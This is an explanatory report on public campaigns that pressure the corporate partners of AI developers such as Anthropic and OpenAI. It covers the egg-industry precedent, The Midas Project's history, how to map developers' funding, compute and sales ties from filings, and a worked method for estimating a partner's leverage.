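# Campaigns aimed at the corporate partners of AI developers: investors, clouds, chipmakers, app stores and customers

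## What a campaign against a corporate partner is

A partner campaign tries to change what an AI developer does by putting organised public pressure on a company that funds it, supplies it, distributes its products or buys from it. A developer is a company that trains leading general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. The partner may be a cloud provider, chipmaker, bank, app store or large customer. Nonprofits usually run these campaigns, but shareholders and a partner's own employees can too.

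The campaigner looks for a pressure point, meaning a commercial tie that the partner could use to hurt the developer's business or impose a condition on it. For example, a cloud provider could refuse to rent out more computing capacity or write a safety requirement into the next contract. The word "leverage" covers both how much a partner could hurt a developer's business by acting and how likely the partner is to act.

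This report is for people who need to plan a campaign, people whose company has just received a list of demands, and people who fund, regulate or report on either side. By the end, they should be able to trace a developer's commercial ties, estimate the leverage in each, identify the legal limits, and check a claim that a campaign changed something.

### An example from the egg trade

Foodservice companies run the cafeterias of universities, hospitals and stadiums under contract. At the start of 2015, Aramark, one of the largest, was buying liquid eggs from farms that kept hens in battery cages, wire enclosures too small for a bird to spread its wings. The Humane League, an American animal-welfare charity, tried to end the use of these cages by pressuring the companies that bought the eggs.

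In February 2015, The Humane League went one step further along the supply chain with *Stop Supporting Animal Cruelty*, a petition to Arizona State University, an Aramark client. Signatories asked the university's leadership to urge Aramark to give up battery-cage eggs, and said they would withdraw their support from the university until it ended its contract with Aramark. The petition drew 424 supporters.

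A company of Aramark's size can do without 424 diners, but losing a university contract is more serious. Tyler Johnston, who worked at The Humane League before he founded the AI watchdog group The Midas Project, has explained that a company that sells to other businesses has few customers, each worth a great deal. The prospect of one hospital or university taking a multi-million-dollar contract to a rival is therefore especially threatening. Johnston says public opinion still matters because universities and hospitals know that their students and patients care.

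The foodservice company then has two costs to compare. Its campaign cost is what it suffers by refusing: lost business, lost staff time, a damaged reputation, and perhaps legal or political trouble. Its concession cost is what it loses by agreeing, which here means paying for different eggs and finding farms that can supply them. Fergus (2026), in *2026 Eggsposé*, a progress review for The Humane League, argues that the concession cost is unusually low in foodservice. The companies work under long contracts and know months ahead roughly how many meals they will serve, and egg suppliers want steady orders like these before they invest in new hen housing.

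Sodexo, Aramark and Compass Group, the three largest food-service contractors, agreed within weeks of one another to stop buying liquid eggs from caged hens. Sustainable Brands' *Humane League Campaigns Prompt Sweeping Improvements to Animal Welfare in Food Industry* gives the Humane League's account, in which students petitioned administrators to end dining contracts during less than two months of intensive campaigning, and the result was nearly three million hens a year out of cages. Fortune (2015) reported that the Humane Society of the United States had also worked with nearly 100 corporations, including Aramark, and listed the same three commitments among the results. Neither account establishes whether the petitions, the talks or a rival's example persuaded each company.

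The Humane League later returned to this method with a guide meant partly for the institutions that hire foodservice companies, which it announced in the press notice *New Guide Informs Students, Educators How Their Campus Cafeteria Food Is Sourced* (2022). Activists then leafleted in cafeterias that Sodexo ran and carried a petition with more than 39,000 signatures to the company's headquarters. The Humane League says that Sodexo responded to all three of its demands and that the campaigners moved on to Compass. Foodservice companies have a mixed record of keeping their promises, though. Fergus lists five that fully kept their cage-free commitments and four that deleted theirs.

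In AI, the developer corresponds to the egg farm, the partner to Aramark, and the partner's large client to the university. A farm that loses Aramark's order may sell its caged eggs to someone else. Any partner campaign faces this problem, called displacement, in which the business that one partner refuses moves to another supplier or another developer and the practice the campaigners oppose continues.

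### The layers of partners

A developer's partners fall into five layers.

- Investors and lenders provide money, in exchange for shares or repayment.
- Cloud providers rent out computing power, and several also resell the developers' models.
- Chipmakers and data-centre companies supply the processors, buildings and electricity behind that computing power. (Compute is the usual short word for the chips and data-centre capacity that train and run AI models.)
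- Distributors, such as app stores and well-known brands that build a model into their products, put it in front of users.
- Customers, both businesses and governments, pay to use it.

One company can be several kinds of partner at once. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that Anthropic described its cloud providers as investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors in the prospectus it published in October 2026 before a planned share sale. A campaigner who presses Amazon about Anthropic is pressing a company that earns money from Anthropic's growth and also competes with Anthropic.

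Anthropic also has a few large clients. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, its five largest customers accounted for about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none made up more than 10%.

### How it differs from a boycott, a strike, a lawsuit and lobbying

A partner campaign puts pressure on one company to bring about change at another. This distinguishes it from a consumer boycott, in which many small buyers stop buying, and from a strike, in which employees stop working to get something from their employer. A partner campaign may still use either as a tactic, and the Arizona State petition had a small element of a boycott.

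In November 2026 four nonprofits sued AI developers directly, which means they have to persuade a judge. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), is against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies, and relies on a California statute about unfair business practices. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the plaintiffs want a court order to stop further development of the most advanced models. Google is a defendant because it develops AI itself. The case would have been a partner campaign if the nonprofits had instead publicly pressed Google, as an investor in Anthropic, to make Anthropic change its practices.

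Lobbyists appeal to lawmakers and officials. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists three advocacy groups, Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, as sponsors of the state's bill on large AI developers. Governments also act on their own. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so in October, according to the Hindustan Times. Those suits are government acts, and crediting them to a campaign would require evidence that the campaign caused them.

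The target of a campaign can be disputed. When Johnston gave his foodservice example in an online discussion, a commenter objected that the real target must have been the university. Johnston proposed two tests, which were whose name appears in the campaign materials and which institution could end the campaign by doing what the campaigners ask. He thought both pointed to the foodservice company. The tests give a less clear answer for the Arizona State petition, which names both the university and Aramark. Either could have ended the campaign, Aramark by changing its eggs or the university by changing its caterer.

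The second test is more useful for AI. A cloud provider can add a clause to its contracts if campaigners ask for one, but it may have no way to make a developer stop training a model. Campaigns making either demand count as partner campaigns. So does the campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences, an animal-testing company. Activists pursued its financiers and suppliers, in part by criminal means.

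### Why campaigners go round the developer

Campaigners usually target a partner because it is easier to pressure than the developer. A privately held developer has no public annual meeting where outside investors can put a motion to a vote. If the founders control the company, they may hold such a meeting and still ignore the result. A developer that sells mainly to other businesses also has few consumers who could boycott it. Its partner, however, may be publicly traded and well known to consumers.

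These descriptions fit some developers better than others, and they fit less well than they did a year ago. Google and Meta have been publicly listed for years. SpaceX, which now includes xAI, raised $86 billion in its June 2026 listing, and Anthropic aimed to list in the week of November 16, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*. The same article reports that OpenAI put off its listing until 2027, but OpenAI already has a consumer brand in ChatGPT.

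The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz read the relevant parts of Anthropic's prospectus closely and concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share. If he is right, people who buy Anthropic stock after a listing would have little say in the company, and Amazon's shareholders might be a better audience for a campaigner than Anthropic's.

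Some partners also attract campaigns because they publish rules. App stores set conditions that every app must meet, and cloud providers have acceptable use policies. Asking a partner to apply an existing rule is a smaller request than asking it to create one, and a refusal is harder to explain. None of this helps if the partner depends on the developer more than the developer depends on it.

### How the idea reached AI safety

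Corporate campaigning came into AI safety largely from the animal movement, and much of the early discussion took place on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to work out where effort and money do the most good. One post there is titled "Corporate campaigns work". Johnston announced The Midas Project on the forum in 2024.

Johnston's argument began from a market failure in which AI companies were racing one another and cutting corners, while consumers who told pollsters they worried about AI had no obvious way to act on that worry as customers. He thought regulation was the most promising answer, but it was coming too slowly and nobody yet knew which safeguards would prove most useful. In the meantime, he argued, activists could do for AI safety what they had done for hen welfare, by singling out the companies that lagged furthest behind and setting off a race to the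 top. He conceded that public campaigns can overshoot, and cited nuclear power and genetically modified crops as cases where he thought they had.

The first campaign targeted Cognition directly, without involving a partner. Cognition was a start-up valued at $2 billion that sold Devin, an AI agent for writing software. Johnston said that he could find no safety policy published by the company and that it had not answered his emails. He wanted it to release a policy like those leading developers already had, based on tests for dangerous capabilities.

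Commenters raised several objections. One asked why the group's website did not show who ran it, and said that, as far as a visitor could tell, the group might be a competitor of the company it was attacking. Johnston answered that public filings would show the group's leadership and funding, and that he wanted to protect individual contributors because the work might make powerful enemies.

Another commenter questioned the choice of Cognition because, as far as he knew, it trained no large models of its own and built its product on other companies' models. If he was right, Cognition was a customer of the developers, but the campaign was still a direct one because it concerned Cognition's own conduct. Johnston largely accepted that the big developers mattered more. He said he had deliberately started small because larger targets take more resources to win against, and animal groups had worked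 their way up from local restaurants to McDonald's.

The most probing comment questioned how much leverage such campaigns have. The commenter believed that animal campaigns had only ever influenced companies that sell to the public, and that AI companies probably feared losing staff or attracting regulation more than bad publicity. He suggested that campaigns might do better to address employees, policymakers and investors. Johnston replied with the foodservice example and a count of 586 animal-welfare commitments from food manufacturers and 60 from distributors, at least some of which sell only to other businesses. The commenter withdrew his claim about business suppliers. That was fair, although the figures count promises rather than changes in practice. Johnston thanked him for the advice but left the point about staff and regulators largely unanswered.

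Toward the end of 2024, Johnston reported the results in a funding application for The Midas Project. Cognition had released an acceptable use policy, which covers what customers may do with a product, but not the testing policy he had asked for. He named the "weak track record from our first campaign" as probably the best argument against funding the group, which had spent less than $25,000 since the summer and had one full-time employee. Johnston suspected that companies begin to take a threat to their reputation seriously only once a campaign reaches a certain size. He said that without signs of clear impact, he would consider closing the group or changing its strategy.

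The Midas Project did change course, and now describes itself as a watchdog. Most of its visible work is investigating developers and publicising what it finds, including through videos by Woodhouse. *Guess Who Doesn't Think Human Extinction is Sci Fi?* introduces the first of these. In June 2025 the group published a long dossier on OpenAI's history and plans to restructure, according to the Tech Oversight Project's press release *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Johnston still draws on his earlier work, and the show notes to the Future of Life Institute's *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics* list animal-rights watchdog tactics among the topics of the interview.

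OpenAI subpoenaed the group in 2025, during its litigation with Elon Musk. Johnston complained that OpenAI was in effect demanding a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about the restructuring (Fortune, 2025). The Decoder reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer defended a similar subpoena to the nonprofit Encode by saying the company wanted to uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. The forum commenter had wondered about much the same thing a year earlier.

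In 2026 the group turned to SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the group accused OpenAI in February of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that can also operate independently over long periods, which it believed this one could not. By September the group had alleged at least three breaches that year, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian report that relays Fortune's coverage. OpenAI disputes those allegations too.

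## Who funds, supplies and distributes the leading AI developers

No developer publishes a list of its partners, so anyone planning or answering a partner campaign has to assemble one from filings, announcements and press reports. These sources can give different amounts for the same contract or leave out the developer's name. Anthropic is a good developer to practise on because its October 2026 prospectus describes its main contracts, and many of its suppliers publish accounts that a reader can compare with it.

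### Where to look

In the United States, a company files its prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, on Form S-1. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 26 October. A prospectus must describe the company's main contracts, large shareholders and risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them, so it is the best single source for this information. The risk section is a poor guide to how likely each danger is, because lawyers who fear lawsuits list every one they can think of.

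A prospectus also has gaps. Anthropic did not name its largest customers. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026), it left its table of contractual obligations blank in the first confidential draft, five confidential amendments and the public October version, and filled it in only on 2 November, so the October version does not show the total.

Partners listed in the United States file annual and quarterly reports, and a short notice after a major event. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with everything its partners had filed in 2026. Of the eighteen ties to suppliers, investors and hosts it covered, both sides named each other in only four, those with Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX. In eight, only Anthropic named the partner, and in four, only the partner named Anthropic. One of those last four is Akamai, to which Anthropic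 has promised about $11.6 billion over seven years.

Suppliers mostly name a customer when the contract is large compared with their own sales. Akamai names Anthropic, whose contract is worth about 39% of Akamai's revenue each year. Google's contract is roughly ten times as large but is worth only about 4% of the revenue of its parent, Alphabet, which refers to "a private company". Amazon is an exception, naming Anthropic although the contract is worth 1.5% of its revenue. Broadcom and SpaceX each named Anthropic once in 2026, then wrote "our customer" and "Customer B" in their quarterly reports.

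A search of the SEC's database for a developer's name will therefore find the suppliers for which the developer is a big customer, but may miss the largest ones. Searching for the contract's amount, signing date and length also helps.

Announcements are usually the earliest source on a deal, but the least detailed. Companies tend to lead with the largest number available and leave out how either side can cancel. In mid-2026, *Meet the father of Claude*, an InterCapital note for investors, counted only about $145 billion of disclosed compute commitments, because Anthropic had put no dollar figure on its deal with Google and Broadcom. That was about a third of the total in a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus, which was above $417 billion by early 2026, according to Reuters coverage cited in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026).

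### How to record and grade a tie

Each line of the map should give the payer, the payee, what is being sold, the dates, and whether the amount is a minimum, a maximum or an estimate. It should also give who can cancel and when, and the source document and its date. Most errors in published lists come from leaving out one of these details, usually the cancellation terms.

Then each amount needs a grade:

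- An announced amount is one that the parties say they intend, for instance in a press release or a letter of intent.
- A contracted amount is one that somebody has signed for. If either side can cancel, or if payment depends on a condition, the entry should show how much remains firm.
- A delivered amount is money already paid, or computing capacity already running.

SpaceX disclosed in its prospectus in May 2026 that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, and that either side could end the agreement with 90 days' notice (quoted in Willison, 2026). The figure in the headline of Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) is the total for the full term. By October the total had grown to "up to" $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s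 IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

Either side can still leave on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. After that, if Anthropic decides to leave, it can't owe much more than three months' payments, or about $9.3 billion. The map should show $120.5 billion as the ceiling and $9.3 billion as the firm commitment.

When two sources differ, the later one is usually the better one to use. Anthropic's minimum payment to Google, for example, was $111 billion in a draft that The Wall Street Journal saw, $114.5 billion in the October prospectus and $121.3 billion in the November amendment, and each figure was correct at its date.

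Some entries on the map are less reliable. Parsewise's *A Story in Numbers*, a web page about recent share listings, reports a second SpaceX contract, under which Google rents computing capacity for $920 million a month. This would be an important tie because it would make one developer a large customer of another. The map should treat it as an unconfirmed lead until someone traces the figure to a filing by SpaceX or Alphabet.

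### What Anthropic has promised its suppliers

The table below follows the list of contracts that Tom's Hardware compiled from the October prospectus. It uses the higher Google minimum of 2 November, from Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). TPUs are AI chips that Google designs.

| Supplier | What Anthropic gets | Contracted amount | Term | Who can leave |
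|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | TPUs on lease | About $161.2bn in rent, before interest | Five-year leases, the first from 2026 | Anthropic cannot, short of a default |
| Google | TPU capacity | At least $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic, only after a serious breach by Google |
| SpaceX's AI arm | Nvidia chips | Up to $120.5bn | Into 2029 | Either side, on 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
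| Amazon | Cloud capacity, partly on Amazon's own chips | At least $110bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic, only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | Cloud capacity on Nvidia chips | At least $44.9bn | November 2026 to May 2033 | Anthropic, after a serious breach or for capacity not delivered |
| Nscale | Nvidia chips | Up to $44.6bn | Into 2033 | Anthropic, in limited cases such as missed delivery targets |
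| Lambda | Nvidia chips | About $41.3bn | Into 2034 | Either side, for $34.9bn of it, if Lambda does not secure a building in time |
| AMD | AMD chips | No fixed sum, expected to exceed $20bn | First capacity in 2027 | Anthropic, only after a serious breach by AMD |

The reported promises to Amazon and SpaceX match this list. The widely repeated total of "roughly $800 billion" needs more caution, because Anthropic had not published a total when people began to quote it. Tom's Hardware added up the contracts and reached $782 billion to $807 billion, and Zvi Mowshowitz also wrote of roughly $800 billion. MarketWatch put potential spending at up to $807 billion, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warned against reading that figure as fixed liabilities. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*,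 counted at least $475 billion for cloud capacity and as much as $750 billion with chip leases included. These sums mix minimums, maximums and estimates.

On 2 November, Anthropic put its total commitments at $895.4 billion. Eight days later it raised the figure to $900.9 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Nearly all of it is for compute and infrastructure, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts the portion falling before the end of 2030 at $451.6 billion.

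Infobae reports that $213.8 billion of the 2 November total is subject to cancellation rights or to conditions such as financing, buildings and regulatory approval. That leaves about $682 billion firm. National Law Review notes that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under arrangements with no fixed amount.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, about 1% of what it has now promised. Less than a third of that spending went on serving customers. Its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft oblige it to pay at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. But Sean (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic pays only as the clouds deliver the capacity. If a cloud provider finishes a data centre late, Anthropic's payments start late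 too.

Anthropic's bills will now rise quickly. It owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, slightly more than it would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace of about $17 billion a quarter. It can pay, since it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before its listing. It has little spare computing capacity. When demand exceeded what its long-term contracts covered, it bought $5 billion of compute at short notice, at prices it described as much higher.

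Anthropic's contracts commit it to a larger minimum payment to Google than to Amazon, over fewer years. Spread evenly, the minimums come to about $16.5 billion a year for Google and $11 billion for Amazon. Yet when Anthropic and Amazon struck their deal in April, Anthropic called Amazon's cloud its primary provider for training and for its most important workloads, according to Hindustan Times.

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which is not in the table, makes most of the world's advanced chips, including those that Nvidia, AMD and Google design. Anthropic told investors that TSMC has at times been unable to meet demand, which left Anthropic short of chips, and that new factories elsewhere may not reduce this dependence in the foreseeable future. The Tribune's *Anthropic warns TSMC disruptions could hit AI chip supply, threaten business* quotes the passages at length. Chen's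 *Anthropic's IPO filing puts TSMC, HBM, direct leasing at the center* (2026) describes a similar dependence on a few makers of memory chips, most of them in East Asia.

The map should therefore have a second tier for suppliers' suppliers. TSMC's entry would have no amount next to it, because Anthropic's money reaches TSMC through the companies that order the chips.

### Where Anthropic's sales come from

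Channel revenue comes from sales that a developer makes through another company's platform. For Anthropic, these platforms are the big cloud services. A business with an Amazon account, for example, can use Anthropic's Claude models through it. Amazon bills the business, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic.

According to 龙's account of the draft prospectus, this route brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47%, or about $2.16 billion, in 2025, when it ran through Amazon and Google. The 2026 figure is 48%, which Hindustan Times dates to the first half of the year and ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) dates to January to September. An entry on the map should give both periods until the discrepancy is resolved, though the share is about half in either case.

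The 47% and 48% figures are not directly comparable because the 2026 figure also includes Microsoft. The share that runs through Amazon and Google alone may have fallen.

Accounting also affects the percentage. Anthropic counts everything the customer pays as revenue and books the cloud's fee as a marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. OpenAI has told investors and staff that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replies that accounting rules require this treatment because it sets the price and delivers the service. Subtracting the fees, which Reuters estimated at $351 million for 2025, lowers that year's channel share from 47% to about 43%, which is still a heavy dependence.

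Those fees came to about 16 cents for each dollar sold through the clouds. The 2026 figure is harder to work out because Anthropic groups the clouds with other channel partners. Payments to the whole group rose by $2.7 billion in the first half, which would be about 35 cents per dollar of cloud sales if the clouds received all of it, but they may have received less.

Cloud providers also collect customers' payments for AI developers. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, 60% of which was due through Amazon and Google.

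Anthropic discloses less about its final customers. According to ITPro, two unnamed customers each accounted for 12% of revenue in 2025, and no single customer reached that share in the first nine months of 2026. Around 250 organisations spend at least $10 million a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Identifying them requires searching the customers' own announcements and, for public bodies, procurement records.

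Kahn reports that much of Anthropic's revenue comes from contracts that let the customer cut back or stop with little or no notice. In June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of signed sales still to deliver, a small amount compared with what it has promised to pay suppliers. How much these contract terms help a campaigner depends on whether customers would actually leave.

### Who owns a share of Anthropic

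Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after the company and some existing shareholders sold stock at $83 a share. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts the amount raised at a record $81.3 billion. Business partners bought another $26 billion of shares directly from the company. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) names AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC as buyers. All six make, design or rent out hardware that Anthropic depends on.

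Anthropic's largest outside shareholders are Amazon, with 14.7% of the stock after the listing, and Google, with 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Neither company's Anthropic shares carry voting rights.

Other published figures exist for the same stakes, so a careful map includes the basis for each percentage. In October Bloomberg calculated roughly 9% for Amazon and at least 6.6% for Google on a fully diluted basis, which also counts shares that options and similar rights could create. Amazon also holds convertible notes, which are loans it can exchange for stock, and would own 23.8% if it converted all of them.

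Even the two parties to an investment can value it differently. At the end of September, Amazon valued its Anthropic notes at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion. Cape Fear Advisors found no full explanation for the gap, though the two companies measure value from different positions.

### When one company is investor, supplier and rival

A single partner can fill several roles. Google, for example, has invested about $23 billion in Anthropic and promised $20 billion more if Anthropic meets performance targets. It supplies Anthropic with chips and cloud capacity under the contract worth at least $121.3 billion, and it resells Claude to its own cloud customers for a fee. It also develops Gemini, a family of models that competes with Claude for the same customers.

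Anthropic warned investors that its cloud partners can see its prices and contract terms and could favour their own models. Anthropic could move its work elsewhere, but it says that would be slow and expensive.

The map therefore has one line per role rather than one per company. A campaigner who asks "Google" to act needs to know whether the request would go to the people who manage the investment, the people who sell cloud capacity or the people who build Gemini, and those groups may want different things.

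### When the money comes back

Critics of the industry's finances complain of circular financing. In its simplest form, a company invests in a developer, which then spends the money on that company's products. Anthropic's arrangement with Broadcom is a more elaborate example.

In a deal announced on 26 October 2026, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to provide $63 billion to a new company that buys chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom makes its sale at once, even though Anthropic pays over several years.

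Broadcom also carries some of the risk. If Anthropic stops paying, the equipment goes up for sale, and Broadcom has agreed to cover any shortfall between the sale price and 72.5% of the amount still outstanding. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026), which draws on Fortune's reporting, puts Broadcom's maximum exposure at about $43 billion.

An earlier agreement, which dates from March 2026, lets Anthropic cover some of its lease payments by giving Broadcom convertible notes. The limit is $42 billion, and the standard interest rate is 9%. Anthropic could therefore pay part of the rent on Broadcom's equipment with money borrowed from Broadcom.

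Such deals are defensible because the equipment is expensive, the developer's income is growing but uncertain, and the seller knows better than a bank what used chips are worth. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, says Broadcom needs them to compete with Nvidia, which supports some of its large buyers in similar ways. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School worries that the guarantees make individual lenders safer but concentrate risk in the wider financial system.

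Anyone who maps such a tie should record the loan, the guarantee and the purchase separately, but not add them together as if they were independent sources of support. If the customer fails, a supplier that has lent it money could lose the loan as well as a sale.

### OpenAI without a prospectus

OpenAI has put off its listing and has filed for it only confidentially, according to Tom's Hardware. Information about its ties therefore has to come from announcements and its partners' accounts, and is older and less certain than the information about Anthropic's.

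Microsoft is OpenAI's longest-standing large partner. In October 2025 the two companies announced that Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI and that OpenAI had contracted to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it bid before anyone else to supply OpenAI's compute.

OpenAI used that freedom at once, announcing a contract with Amazon in November 2025 worth $38 billion over seven years. In February 2026 the two companies said they would expand it by $100 billion over eight years, and Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, $35 billion of it subject to conditions. The Wall Street Journal had reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had signed a contract to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over about five years.

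The chip deals are less binding. In September 2025, Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems. (Companies often measure data-centre capacity by the electricity it draws.) A letter of intent generally doesn't bind anyone to the full amount. In February 2026, Nvidia announced a $30 billion investment in the same funding round as Amazon's. The Japanese investor SoftBank added another $30 billion in that round.

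In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to deploy six gigawatts of AMD chips, and AMD gave it the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares for almost nothing as it hits milestones. AMD is in effect paying its customer in stock, which reverses the direction of circular financing. That month, Broadcom and OpenAI also announced ten gigawatts of chips designed by OpenAI, to be installed by the end of 2029, but gave no price.

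None of these announcements shows how much capacity OpenAI has received or how much it has paid. A planner should check each one against the partner's latest quarterly report before relying on it.

### The six developers side by side

The table lists the main outside ties of six developers, with the date of the information in brackets. "Delivered" means money paid, "contracted" means a signed commitment, and "announced" means a stated plan. The Anthropic and SpaceX rows are based mostly on filings and reporting about those filings. The other rows are based largely on company announcements, some more than a year old.

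| Developer | Investors | Clouds | Chips | Distribution | Large customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, about 27% (October 2025). Announced: Amazon $50bn, Nvidia $30bn, SoftBank $30bn (February 2026) | Contracted: Microsoft $250bn (October 2025), Amazon $38bn (November 2025). Announced: Amazon $100bn more (February 2026). Reported as contracted: Oracle $300bn (September 2025) | Announced: Nvidia 10 GW (September 2025), AMD 6 GW and Broadcom 10 GW (October 2025) | Its own ChatGPT app, Microsoft's cloud, Apple's Siri (2024) | US Defense Department. Contracted: up to $200m (June 2025) |
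| Anthropic | Delivered: Amazon about $18bn, Google about $23bn. Contracted, with conditions: Amazon up to $15bn, Google $20bn (October 2026). $26bn share sale to partners (November 2026) | Contracted: Google at least $121.3bn, Amazon at least $110bn, Microsoft at least $44.9bn, SpaceX up to $120.5bn but cancellable (November 2026) | Contracted: Broadcom leases of $161.2bn. Also Amazon, Nvidia and AMD chips (October 2026) | Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, 48% of revenue (2026) | Unnamed. Five largest about 25% of revenue (January to September 2026) |
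| Google | Alphabet's public shareholders | Its own. Lead only: rents from SpaceX at $920m a month (2026) | Its own TPUs, which Broadcom helps produce (2026) | Its own search engine, phones and cloud. Announced: Apple (January 2026) | US Defense Department. Contracted: up to $200m (July 2025) |
| Meta | Public shareholders | Mostly its own. Contracted: CoreWeave, up to $14.2bn (September 2025) | Nvidia and AMD, plus some of its own design | Its own apps, including Facebook and WhatsApp | Earns mainly from advertisers |
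| xAI/SpaceX | Public shareholders since June 2026 | Its own Colossus data centres (May 2026) | Nvidia | Its own social network, X | Anthropic, as a buyer of compute (October 2026). US Defense Department. Contracted: up to $200m (July 2025) |
| Mistral (France) | ASML, a maker of chip-making machines, €1.3bn for about 11% (September 2025). Also Nvidia and Microsoft | Rents capacity. Announced: its own data centre near Paris (2025) | Nvidia | Microsoft's cloud (February 2024) | CMA CGM, a shipping company. Announced: €100m (April 2025) |

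Google has the fewest outside partners. It owns its cloud, designs its main AI chips and reaches users through its own products, and it can pay for all this with income from its other businesses. Meta and SpaceX own most of their data centres and their main route to users, but they buy their chips from outside. SpaceX has spare computing capacity, and in its prospectus it described training its next model, Grok 5, at one of its own sites while renting capacity to Anthropic.

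OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power and have raised money from the companies that supply it, so a campaign could put pressure on each of them through several partners. Mistral is much smaller but has similar arrangements. Even Google needs TSMC, which manufactures both Google's chips and Nvidia's.

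## Estimating leverage and choosing what to ask for

The size of a contract is a poor guide to leverage. A developer may be able to replace a very large supplier within weeks, and a partner that could do real damage may have no reason to do it. For each relationship on the map, a planner therefore has to estimate separately how much the partner could harm the developer by acting and whether it would act.

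### How much a partner could hurt the developer

A rough estimate takes three numbers:

loss = monthly value through the partner × share that cannot be rerouted × months to replace it

The monthly value is what the developer gets through the partner each month, such as sales or computing capacity. The share that cannot be rerouted is the part the developer could not quickly get elsewhere, and the last number is how long the developer would go without it.

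Anthropic's sales through the clouds provide an example. Kahn gives Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 as $16.28 billion, or about $2.7 billion a month. The clouds' share, at 48%, is about $1.3 billion a month. Suppose Amazon, Google and Microsoft all stopped reselling Claude on the same day, half of those sales could not move to Anthropic directly, and Anthropic needed three months to replace them. Anthropic would lose about $2 billion in sales. The sales figures come from Anthropic's prospectus, but the one-half and the three months are guesses, so this is an illustration rather than a forecast.

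That is about three weeks' revenue. It would hurt, but Anthropic's cash reserves would easily cover it. The next table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row.

| Assumption | Anthropic's lost sales |
|---|---|
| Starting case: three clouds, half of sales stuck, three months | $2.0bn |
| Sales at the third-quarter pace of about $5.7bn a month | $4.1bn |
| 10% of sales stuck | $0.4bn |
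| 90% of sales stuck | $3.5bn |
| One month to replace them | $0.7bn |
| Twelve months to replace them | $7.8bn |
| Amazon acts alone, with half of cloud sales, a quarter of them stuck | $0.5bn |

Because the formula multiplies its inputs, the least certain input affects the answer most. Monthly sales vary by a factor of about two, depending on which quarter the planner uses. The stuck share could plausibly vary by a factor of nine, and the replacement time by a factor of twelve. A planner with one week for research should spend it on the replacement time, finding out how long large customers take to approve a new supplier and how many already have an account with the developer.

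The estimate leaves out both savings and losses. Anthropic would save the fees it pays the clouds, but some customers, whose contracts make switching easy, would try a competitor during the interruption and not come back.

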